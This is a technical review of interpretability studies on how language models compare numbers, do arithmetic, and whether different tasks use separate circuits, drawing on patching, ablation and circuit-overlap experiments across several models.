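1. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the end of the prompt to the start year and copy it to the final position.
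2. The MLP block in layer 8 processes this information, mostly for the benefit of later MLP blocks.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year. The block in layer 11 mainly raises roughly the first 50 of them, which favours wars of a plausible length.

This circuit passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. It preserved 89.5 per cent of the original score when the rest of the model had counterfactual activity. When only the circuit had counterfactual activity, the score fell to −36.6 points, which means the model favoured endings that were too early.

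No single neuron performs the comparison. If the start year is s, neuron i changes the logit of a possible ending y by

aᵢ(s) · wᵢ(y)

The activation aᵢ(s) depends on the start year, but the pattern of endings that the neuron promotes, wᵢ(y), is fixed. A single neuron can therefore strengthen or weaken its pattern but cannot move the cut-off from 32 to 57. The cut-off can move when many such patterns are added together. The ten most important neurons in the layer-10 block together produced an imperfect cut-off, and including more neurons made it sharper.

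The circuit also works outside the original sentences. It preserved 98.8 per cent of the score on sentences in which something started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9 per cent on price ranges. On a rising list of years it preserved only 67.8 per cent, but 90.3 per cent after Hanna and colleagues added one MLP block and two heads. GPT-2 small also used the circuit on prompts where the circuit gives the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model predicted later years. After "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have completed correctly, the model used other components and repeated 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general understanding of numbers, since the MLP blocks could be storing a table of which years follow which.

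They also found that the relevant heads represent the start years in numerical order along a curve. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. An orderly representation is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it, even if it looks like a natural basis for comparing numbers.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisited the circuit with cross-layer transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the start year, so they would promote 62 even after 90. Another was active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promoted endings between about 10 and 30. Many such narrow features, covering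 different ranges, could together perform a comparison. However, Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt with the start year 1711, which biases the selection towards features that suit small start years. Its transcoder also reached a token accuracy of only 59 per cent, so the features describe GPT-2 small incompletely.

### How the numbers reach the last token

To add, a model must combine two numbers into a third, while a comparison needs only a cut-off. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, does arithmetic. They asked it questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", covering all four basic operations, and patched the output of every attention and MLP block at each position.

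The early MLP blocks mattered at the number tokens. Attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 then mattered at the last token, followed by MLP blocks around layer 20. This suggests that attention brings the two numbers to the last token, where the later MLP blocks combine them. But those later MLP blocks might instead only pass the numbers along.

To separate these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the operands should still have an effect, while patching one that carries the result should have almost none. They also tested two tasks without calculation. The table shows the share of the total effect of GPT-J's MLP blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from blocks in the later half of the model at the last token.

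| Task | Share from late MLP blocks (%) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with different results | 40.2 |
| Arithmetic, with different numbers but the same result | 4.4 |
| Finding a number stated in the prompt | 8.7 |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2 |

The fall from 40.2 to 4.4 per cent is strong evidence that the late blocks carry the result. The pattern was similar in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. The attention blocks had much the same effect whether or not the result changed, as expected if they carry the operands. Results from the number-finding task also indicate that the late blocks' importance is not simply due to the answer being a number.

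Even the same calculation uses partly different neurons when its wording changes. In GPT-J's layer-19 MLP block, half of the 400 most important outputs, out of 4,096, were the same for sums in digits and sums in words. Arithmetic and number finding shared 22 to 23 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent expected by chance. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extends this comparison to computer code.

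Late MLP blocks also became more important as a model learned the task. Pythia 2.8B showed little activity in these blocks on questions with three numbers. After further training raised its accuracy to about 40 per cent, the late blocks' share rose from 13.5 to 24.7 per cent. This is another reason to choose tasks the model can already do.

Results from a newer model are consistent with the same route. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) starts from an existing circuit, All-for-One, for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. In this circuit, five heads in layers 15 and 16 transfer information, followed by an MLP block in layer 20. The paper also includes two later MLP blocks and two later heads that are causally redundant, even though the heads' output gives a strong signal when converted into token scores. A strong signal near the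 output can be mistaken for the calculation itself, so researchers should patch a component before concluding that it computes the sum.

### Heuristics, rotations and parallel paths

Knowing that the late MLP blocks produce the result does not explain how they add. Three studies from 2025 offer different answers.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the neurons important for arithmetic in several models, including Llama-3 and GPT-J, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an operand or a result in a certain range, or a result with a certain remainder after division. It then promotes all the answers that fit. For 17 + 25, one neuron might promote answers between 35 and 50 and another those ending in 2, and only 42 fits both. Removing the neurons for one heuristic reduced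 accuracy more on the sums it covered than on other sums, which supports the idea that the models use these neurons to calculate their answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same process as a rotation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B and found that these models represent a number n partly by its position on circles with different periods. For a circle of period T, the coordinates are

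cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

On a circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 17 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. Their angles add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, which is the position of every number that ends in 2. On a circle of period 100, the same addition gives 151.2 degrees, the position of 42. The circles and a straight-line component for overall size together form a helix. Patching in fitted helices preserved much of the models' performance, which is stronger evidence than the geometry alone. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation the neurons use to add the angles.

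In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is in the low nineties, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. The paths combine to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did not match what the researchers found. Their method relies on cross-layer transcoders, which give an approximate account of one prompt at a time.

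In all three accounts, the model combines coarse information about the size of the answer with precise information about its last digit. The size can come from range heuristics, the period-100 circle or the estimating path, and the last digit from remainder heuristics, the period-10 circle or the last-digit path. A neuron that is most active when the answer ends in 2 could count as a heuristic in one account and as one point on a circle of period 10 in another.

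Studies disagree about whether a single procedure organises the components that do arithmetic. If a model adds by rotating its representations of numbers, the same operation should work for every pair, whereas a model with a collection of separate rules should fail wherever a rule is missing, and its errors should cluster around particular numbers. The experiment by Nikankin and colleagues supports separate rules but is not decisive, because removing some of the neurons that implement a rotation could also damage some sums more than others. A sharper test would change only the model's last-digit information and check whether the answer moves to the nearest number with the new last digit equally for all pairs. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which swaps operands and operators between sums, still treats a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

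### Looking for the carry

None of the three accounts requires the model to represent a carry as a separate variable. MIB tests for one directly. In 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, they add up to 7, so it is 0. The hypothesis is that the model computes

tens digit = 1 + 2 + carry

Replacing the carry of 1 with 0 changes the tens digit from 4 to 3. The last digit stays at 2 because the patch does not change the original last digits. The model should therefore answer 32. An answer of 77 would mean the patch had transferred the whole result, and 42 would mean it had changed nothing the answer depends on.

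Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in the residual stream at two positions, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. They tried DAS, swapping the whole vector, and learning which dimensions to swap. They applied the last method to the original dimensions, to principal components, and to features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a vector as a large set of features with only a few active. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

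| Method | Gemma-2 2B (%) | Llama-3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 35 (31) | 65 (54) |
| Selected dimensions | 43 (33) | 58 (47) |
| Selected principal components | 44 (32) | 56 (37) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 44 (32) | 55 (38) |
| Whole vector | 35 (29) | 45 (35) |

A patch that did nothing would score about 25 per cent on this test. Half of the test pairs are random, and swapping the carry should leave the answer unchanged in about half of those. The other half always require a change, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. A patch could also succeed on 17 + 75 without isolating the carry, because the answer expected after the swap, 82, is also the answer to 11 + 71. If the other pairs in that half are similar, copying the whole answer would score about 50 per cent overall. Llama-3.1's best score of 65 per cent is only moderately above that level, which Gemma-2 never reaches. Mueller and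 colleagues describe Gemma-2's results as at chance and see only faint signs of a carry in Llama-3.1.

The same methods did much better at transferring an option's position in multiple-choice questions, so the low scores for the carry probably don't mean that the methods never work. Arithmetic isn't hard to localize in general, either. In MIB's circuit tests, EAP-IG circuits for arithmetic in Llama-3.1 had an average distance of 0.00 from the full model's performance, compared with 0.75 for random circuits and 0.22 for the harder ARC questions. Researchers can therefore find the edges that matter for addition without finding a carry in them.

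The results weaken, but don't rule out, the hypothesis that these models use schoolbook addition with an easily separable carry. The carry could be at another position, spread over several layers, or represented non-linearly, as Mueller and colleagues suggest it might be. The low scores would also make sense if the models never compute a carry. A rough estimate of 42 and a last digit of 2 are enough to distinguish 42 from 32, so no separate carry is needed. Positive evidence for this explanation has to come from experiments that change the estimate and the last digit separately.

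The difference between the two models probably arises because Gemma-2 produces its answer one digit at a time, as Mueller and colleagues point out. This makes column addition harder. A person adding on paper works from right to left and learns the carry before writing the tens digit, but Gemma-2 writes the tens digit first, so it must account for the last digits before it begins its answer.

Longer answers also make it harder to interpret a score. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

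log P(answer) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

When a model writes an answer such as 300 one digit at a time, the first digit may take nearly all the calculation, while the zeros may be easy once the 3 is there. Patching the model throughout the answer combines the hard and easy digits in one score, and also finds components that keep track of which digit comes next. Scoring each digit separately avoids this, but gives several circuits instead of one. Stolfo and colleagues faced the same problem with LLaMA 7B, which treats each digit as a separate token, so they allowed only single-digit results for that model.

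### Word problems and written solutions

Tasks that require written solutions are harder to analyze. In one problem from *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha et al., 2025), Joy can read 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the question is how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. A model has to identify the relevant quantities, calculate her reading speed, divide 120 by it, and convert minutes to hours. Qwen-2.5 7B solves the problem correctly, writing that she reads 0.4 pages per minute and needs 300 minutes, or 5 hours.

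The first token after the question is "Joy", which doesn't help locate arithmetic. Once the model has written "0.4", later steps can read the number from the text instead of computing it again, so the calculation is spread across many tokens and runs of the model. A patch that changes an early step also changes the text that every later step receives.

A researcher can isolate one step by supplying part of a correct solution. If the text stops after "120/0.4 =", the next number should be 300. Replacing 120 with 80 throughout gives 200, so the two versions have different first digits and the usual patching methods apply. To isolate how the model reads a number from the question, the researcher can end the text just before the number of minutes and change "20 minutes" to "30 minutes" in the question. Supplying part of the solution gives clean contrasts but doesn't test how the model selects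 which calculation to perform, because the supplied text already specifies it.

Researchers who want to study the whole solution usually remove part of the model and measure how many final answers are still correct. This method loses the matched counterfactual and the continuous score. It also makes small damage look larger in long answers. Suppose every token must be right, and removing a component lowers each token's chance of being right from 99.9 to 99 per cent. The chance of completing a 100-token solution falls from 90 to 37 per cent, while for a three-token answer it falls only from 99.7 to 97 per cent. A component could therefore look specific to mathematics just because the mathematical answers were longer.

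### Removing whole layers

Nepal and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B by setting its weights to zero, so the residual stream passed through that layer almost unchanged. They tested each model on 1,000 primary-school word problems from GSM8K and 500 harder problems from MATH500. They used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, as the control.

Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, lowered accuracy on the mathematical problems by 60 to 80 per cent. On TriviaQA, the largest drops from removing a layer were only 10 to 30 per cent. Nepal and colleagues also tested three further-trained versions from each family, one trained on instructions, one on a stronger model's solutions, and one by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers remained critical, which suggests that the original training determined their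 importance.

The damaged models still wrote fluent solutions. Without layer 23, Qwen set up Joy's problem correctly but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 as 4 and later 480/60 as 96. In these examples, the models chose sensible operations but got the divisions wrong. A few examples cannot establish that the layers are responsible for calculation, but a researcher could test this by inserting the right number after every equals sign. A model that had lost only its ability to calculate should then reach the right answer.

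The results also partly agree with the circuit for three-number sums in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, where the heads that transfer information are in layers 15 and 16. Removing layer 15 might therefore stop the numbers from reaching the place where the model combines them. Layer 18 appears to play a different role, because removing only its MLP block did nearly as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing only its attention heads did little damage. In Qwen's layer 23, both the MLP block and the attention heads mattered.

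TriviaQA is a weak control, however. Its answers are short, and the Qwen models were prompted for concise answers to trivia but step-by-step solutions to the mathematical problems. Some Llama models received a step-by-step prompt for both, so length doesn't fully explain the difference in their results. Even for those models, a trivia response counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in it, whereas a single wrong division can ruin a mathematical solution. Some of the damage may also be spoofing, since Nepal and colleagues used zero ablation. A better control would be a non-mathematical task with answers of similar length in which each step depends on the one before.

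Nepal and colleagues tentatively explain why these layers matter. They grouped the vectors for all tokens into clusters and found that, on mathematical text, the clusters around the critical layers differed most from those in the first layer. On trivia, the clusters changed little. But the researchers used only one long prompt for each task, and they suggest that the clusters may have changed little on trivia because that prompt's tokens were less varied. The difference between the tasks may therefore be due more to the two prompts than to the reasoning they require.

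### Isolating the parameters for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for individual weights instead of layers. They gave each weight a score based on its size and on how active its input was:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to neuron i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of that input over all tokens. A small weight can score highly if its input is very active. Christ and colleagues added up the scores over up to 500 mathematical examples and did the same for examples from another task, either RACE, which tests reading comprehension, or MMLU, which tests general knowledge. In every layer, they took the highest-scoring weights for mathematics and discarded those that also scored highly on the other task.

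In Llama 3.2 1B, the remaining weights made up only 1.51 per cent of the model with MMLU as the comparison and 1.84 per cent with RACE. Setting them to zero removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems, while its scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when Christ and colleagues removed random weights. Without the step that discards shared weights, the procedure destroyed performance on all three tasks. The results were similar in four other models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the procedure was run on different random samples of at least 100 examples, the weights it selected overlapped by about 95 per cent or more.

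Strengthening the weights provides a different kind of evidence, because general damage cannot easily explain an improvement. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. These gains are weaker evidence than the losses, however. Christ and colleagues tested on 200 problems, so the gains amount to 6 to 12 more correct answers. They also tried several multipliers and proportions of weights and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Strengthening random weights helped some models too.

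RACE and MMLU raise the same concern as TriviaQA, since both use multiple-choice questions while GSM8K requires a written solution. In one example, the damaged Llama model's solution became incoherent, which could mean that some of the weights help to produce long, structured text. However, Christ and colleagues found that performance also fell on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, while performance on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande mostly survived. Answer length is therefore less likely to be the full explanation, provided that the intact models scored well above chance on MathQA.

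Christ and colleagues found mathematical weights distributed about evenly across the model's layers and conclude that mathematical ability is spread throughout the model. Nepal and colleagues conclude that it is concentrated in a few layers. The even distribution partly results from Christ and colleagues' method, which takes the same percentage of weights from every layer before discarding the shared ones. A layer can also be critical without containing more mathematical weights than its neighbours, for example if all the information about the operands has to pass through it. Researchers could compare the two methods directly by removing the selected weights from one layer at a time. If removing those in Llama-3.1's layers 15 and 18 caused most of the loss in mathematical performance, both results could be right.

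## Whether different tasks use different parts of a model

Most of the studies described so far located components for one kind of task at a time, often in different models and by different methods. For example, one found an attention head for agreement in Gemma 2B, and another found MLP blocks for arithmetic in GPT-J. Such results cannot show whether agreement and arithmetic use different parts of a model. To test that, researchers have to locate the components for both tasks in the same model by the same method and then compare them.

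### The hypothesis from brain research

In most people, certain areas on the left side of the brain, called the language network, respond strongly to sentences and only weakly to lists of nonwords. They respond to both grammar and word meaning, in speech and writing, but respond little to arithmetic, music or reasoning about other people's thoughts. Evidence from brain damage also suggests that language and arithmetic rely on different areas. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2005 study of patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic, including nested calculations.

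In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) use this research to distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, including word formation, grammar and word meanings. They define it as the computations in the human language network. Functional competence means using language to achieve something, and covers mathematical and logical reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning. Language models are better at formal competence, and Mahowald and colleagues suggest that they might improve at functional competence if they kept the two separate, as the brain does. Developers could build in this separation, or it could emerge during training.

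If a model has developed something like the human language network, formal tasks should share many components with one another and few with functional tasks. Functional tasks need not share components with one another, because in humans they depend on several brain networks. Both predictions about formal tasks have to hold, because if every task had its own components, formal tasks would be separate from functional ones but the model would have nothing like a language network.

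Some neuroscientists reject the division even for the brain, and others disagree about where to draw it, particularly whether word meanings belong with grammar or with knowledge of the world. A failed prediction could therefore mean that the researchers put a task in the wrong group.

### Three ways to compare circuits

The simplest comparison counts edges. For two circuits A and B, the overlap, or intersection over union, is

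IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Recall instead measures how much of B appears in A:

recall(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task, A, performs another task, B. It applies the usual faithfulness formula to B's clean and counterfactual sentences, but the edges that keep their normal activity are those in A's circuit.

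Suppose an agreement circuit has 100 edges, a pronoun circuit has 300, and the two share 40. Together they contain 360 different edges, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 40/360 = 0.11. The shared edges make up 40 per cent of the agreement circuit but only 13 per cent of the pronoun circuit.

Now suppose that the 40 shared edges account for most of the model's performance on agreement. The full model scores 3.0 on "The keys on the cabinet" and −2.0 on the counterfactual, a gap of 5.0. For simplicity, assume that the edges' effects are additive. The shared edges contribute 4.0 of the gap, the agreement circuit's other 60 edges contribute 0.4, and edges outside both circuits contribute 0.6.

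| Edges that keep their normal activity | Agreement score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement circuit | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| Pronoun circuit | 2.0 | 0.80 |

The pronoun circuit does nearly as well as the agreement circuit on the agreement task, despite an IoU of 0.11. The agreement circuit may still do poorly on the pronoun task. If the same 40 edges contribute only 0.5 of a 5.0 gap there, its faithfulness is 0.1. A circuit with high overlap can also fail. It could contain 95 of the 100 agreement edges but lack the ones that carry the subject's number from "keys" to "cabinet".

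Hanna and colleagues argue that an ideal measure would weight each edge by its effect. EAP-IG ranks edges better than it measures their effects, so they use cross-task faithfulness, which is higher when a circuit contains the edges with large effects. But like any faithfulness score, it can also rise when a circuit leaves out harmful edges.

The mismatch in the example also occurs in practice. In Llama-3 8B, Hanna and colleagues compared the year task ("The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18") with the bare expression "1842 < 18". The circuits for the two tasks had a very low IoU but high cross-task faithfulness. When they reworded the year task as a price range or a rising list of numbers, the IoU between versions was 0.25 to 0.31. Even near-identical tasks rarely reached 0.5, so an IoU of 0.3 indicates considerable similarity.

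### Formal and functional tasks in five models

In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick presented early evidence that different tasks share components. They compared the circuits for IOI (the task with Mary and John) and the question about the colours of objects on a table. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. This makes sense because both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it. But the figure is for heads and isn't comparable with an IoU for edges, since two circuits can contain the same heads and connect them differently.

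Hanna and colleagues extended the comparison to ten tasks and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. None had been trained to follow instructions. The table gives the size of the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, averaged over the models. It has eleven rows because the capitals task has a version in each direction.

| Task | Kind | Example and answer | Circuit size (% of edges) |
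|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | Formal | Maria said that → she | 0.40 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Formal | The keys on the cabinet → are | 0.71 |
| Invented plurals | Formal | First, there was one trult. Now there are two → trults | 2.08 |
| Negative polarity | Formal | The customer that the managers liked has → never, not "ever" | 2.24 |
| Word categories | Formal | Roses are a type of → flower | 4.75 |
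| Country to capital | Functional | France, whose capital, → Paris | 0.99 |
| Comparing years | Functional | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 → 43 or later | 1.05 |
| Capital to country | Functional | The reverse of the capital task | 1.78 |
| Coloured objects | Functional | What color is the textbook? → orange | 3.00 |
| IOI | Functional | Mary and John …, John gave a bottle of milk to → Mary | 3.24 |
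| Entity tracking | Functional | Box F contains the → apple | 4.54 |

The median results for pairs of different tasks were as follows.

| Pair | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlaps go against the hypothesis, since formal circuits barely overlap more with one another than with functional circuits. The overlap between formal and functional tasks is low, but well above that of randomly constructed circuits of the same size, which was mostly below 0.02. The strongest similarities are within narrower groups of tasks. The two tasks about capitals had an IoU of 0.43, and IOI, coloured objects and entity tracking averaged 0.27. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by their overlaps, comparing years joined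 agreement, polarity and invented plurals, while word categories joined the three tasks about tracking names and objects. Word categories may have been misclassified as formal, since some researchers count them as knowledge of the world, but that would not explain the result for comparing years.

Differences in circuit size also lower the overlaps. With the average sizes in the table, the IoU between pronoun gender and word categories could not exceed 0.40/4.75, or 0.08, even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. The two smallest circuits and the largest one are all for formal tasks, so low overlap among formal tasks is weaker evidence against a language network than it appears. Recall has no such limit, but it makes large circuits look similar to all the others. Most circuits, whatever their task, contained much of the small pronoun and agreement circuits.

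All the functional tasks use English sentences, so their circuits might include components for reading English. To check this, Hanna and colleagues wrote versions without ordinary sentences, such as "1842 < 18" and "orange textbook, red puzzle, purple cup; textbook:", and tested them in Llama-3 8B. The circuits for these versions still had a low but nonzero overlap with those for the formal tasks. The circuit for plain sums such as "25 + 3 =" contained only 0.15 per cent of the model's edges and did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for comparing years, so two tasks about numbers can use largely different connections.

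An "MLP backbone" makes up much of what the circuits share. Every MLP block in a model belongs to every circuit, and 69 per cent of the edges common to all circuits connect one MLP block to another. These edges run through all the layers, so they cannot just be for early word processing, though they might do some other general job. Excluding this shared network at least halved the size of each circuit, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the backbone does not account for all of the overlap.

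Cross-task faithfulness supports the hypothesis better. Hanna and colleagues measured how well every circuit performed each task, then grouped tasks with similar results. All five formal tasks formed one group, separate from the functional tasks. The two tasks about capitals formed their own group, which the hypothesis allows. The separation also appeared at a faithfulness threshold of 0.90, and was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole components or individual neurons instead of edges.

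This evidence is weaker than the grouping suggests. With a median of 0.11, a formal circuit typically preserves about a tenth of the score on another formal task, so most of these circuits cannot perform each other's tasks. Two tasks can also end up in the same group partly because the same circuits fail on both. The circuits made of components or neurons transferred better, but they contained a quarter or more of the model on average, so some transfer was likely. Their size does not explain why transfer was better within the formal and functional groups than between them.

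Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a loose collection of formal mechanisms, and that several combinations of them can perform the same task. This would explain how circuits that overlap little can still be partly interchangeable. Such a collection also differs from the brain's language network, which responds to all kinds of language in much the same way. If several circuits are each sufficient for a task, none of them is necessary, which counts against there being a module in the strict sense.

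### Controlling for vocabulary and structure

The tasks in that study differ in more than the ability they test. The circuits for "The keys on the cabinet" and "25 + 3 =" might differ only because one processes words and the other digits. Kisako and colleagues designed ten tasks to separate such explanations and ran them on five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families.

| Comparison | Example | Explanation it tests |
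|---|---|---|
| The same sums in digits and in words | "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" | Circuits differ because the vocabulary differs |
| The same expression, calculated or only spelled out | Answering "5" or "two times one plus three" | Circuits are similar because the inputs are similar |
| Parsing an expression and parsing a sentence | "6 + 2 * 5" and "many students study" | Circuits differ because the structure differs |

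The other tasks were a reversed version of spelling out, mathematical word problems, and three of Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks (agreement, pronoun gender and word categories). The models solved only 11 to 37 per cent of the word problems, so Kisako and colleagues used those results only for reference.

The main analysis uses the top 2.5 per cent of edges for every task, which removes the problem of unequal circuit sizes. The next table shows part of the result for Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is the task it had to perform. The diagonal gives each circuit's score on its own task.

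| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Parsing expressions | Parsing sentences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing expressions | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
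| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuit for sums written in words performs sums written in digits as well as the circuit for digits does. These two circuits also overlap more than most pairs, although the overlap between tasks is generally low.

The spelling-out comparison is less clear. The circuit for sums in digits preserves only 0.40 of the spelling score, as expected if calculating and spelling out use different parts. But the spelling circuit preserves 0.48 of the score on sums in digits, which is 80 per cent of what the sums circuit achieves. Kisako and colleagues think that spelling out needs fewer than 2.5 per cent of the edges, and that its circuit therefore contains extra edges that happen to help with sums. When they used the smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, the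 spelling circuits transferred less.

The scoring also weakens this control, because only the first token of the answer counts. The answer "two times one plus three" begins with the first number in the expression, so a model could produce that token without reading the rest. Kisako and colleagues rescored Qwen3-8B on complete answers and found a broadly similar pattern, but they still used first-token scores to find the circuits.

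The parsing tasks test whether a model handles structure the same way in language and arithmetic. Multiplication comes first, so the 2 and the 5 belong together in "6 + 2 * 5", and the 6 and the 2 belong together in "6 * 2 + 5". Short sentences can have the same two structures. In "students often study", "often" belongs with "study", and in "many students study", "many" belongs with "students". The prompt asks which part of an expression to calculate first, or which word is the main one in a sentence's lowest group. Neither question requires calculation. Some linguists hold that language and arithmetic have the same recursive structure, so if a model has a general mechanism for nested structure, both tasks should use it.

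The circuits for expressions and for parsing sentences share little. The expression circuit preserves 0.14 of the score on sentences, and the sentence circuit preserves 0.18 of the score on expressions. In the four other models, these values ranged from −0.04 to 0.26. This is the study's best evidence that the separation does not come from differences in structure alone. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reading, because a model can process "many students study" without naming the main word of a group. The circuit for parsing sentences was also useless for agreement, even though agreement depends on sentence structure too.

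Even within arithmetic, parsing is surprisingly separate from calculation. A person working out 6 + 2 * 5 has to decide what to calculate first, but the circuit for parsing expressions preserves only 0.24 of the score on sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not parse an expression before calculating, and may instead use memorised results or the kind of heuristics described in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. If so, the models would have no parsing step that the two domains could share.

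Kisako and colleagues conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate, but the table shows more separation in one direction than the other. The circuits for sums contribute nothing to agreement, whereas the agreement circuit preserves 0.24 of the score on sums and 0.31 on parsing expressions. Part of the 0.31 seems to come from scoring only the first token, since the figure fell when they scored complete answers. In Llama-3.1 8B, however, the circuit for sums in digits preserved 0.25 of the agreement score.

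The prediction that formal tasks share components has mixed support. In Qwen3-8B, the agreement circuit preserved 0.48 of the pronoun score, but the circuit for word categories preserved only 0.07 of the agreement score and 0.08 of the pronoun score. Kisako and colleagues found moderately similar groupings in all five models.

### Adding commonsense tasks and larger models

Neither study tested the physical and social expectations that commonsense tests usually measure. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language (8 tasks), mathematics, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). In one social item, "Ali just won the competition" should lead to "joyful", and "Ali just lost" to "sad". They adapted two of the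 social tasks from EWoK, the benchmark with the seesaw example. They kept only items where the model answered both versions correctly.

Han and colleagues used attribution patching, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, to score individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, and compared the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone recovered the four domains fairly accurately.

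They then replaced each task's top neurons with their counterfactual activations and tested the model on every other task.

| Neurons replaced | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain (%) | Loss on tasks in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Below 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

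Across all domains, the average loss was 25.9 per cent within a domain and 2.5 per cent between domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects mathematics, logic and code, which supply 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks. Some of those tasks are nearly the same, such as addition in symbols and addition in words, which further raises the average. The social tasks showed less sharing, with a loss of 7.9 per cent.

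Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials, so the neurons might represent topics instead of kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues reply that GPT-2, which represents word meanings but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and everything else. But GPT-2 is also much smaller, which may partly explain the difference. In a separate check, the similarity of the prompts did not fully account for the overlap. Pairing a social task with a physical task that uses the same people and objects would provide stronger evidence.

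These results seem to support separate systems much more strongly than those of Hanna and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Hanna and colleagues collected every edge needed to reproduce 85 per cent of a score, including the MLP backbone, while Han and colleagues compared only the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated effects. Both studies could be right if a model has a small set of influential neurons for each domain and a wide network of connections that many tasks share. Model size may also matter, since the smallest model in Han and colleagues' study is three times as large as the largest in Hanna and colleagues' study.

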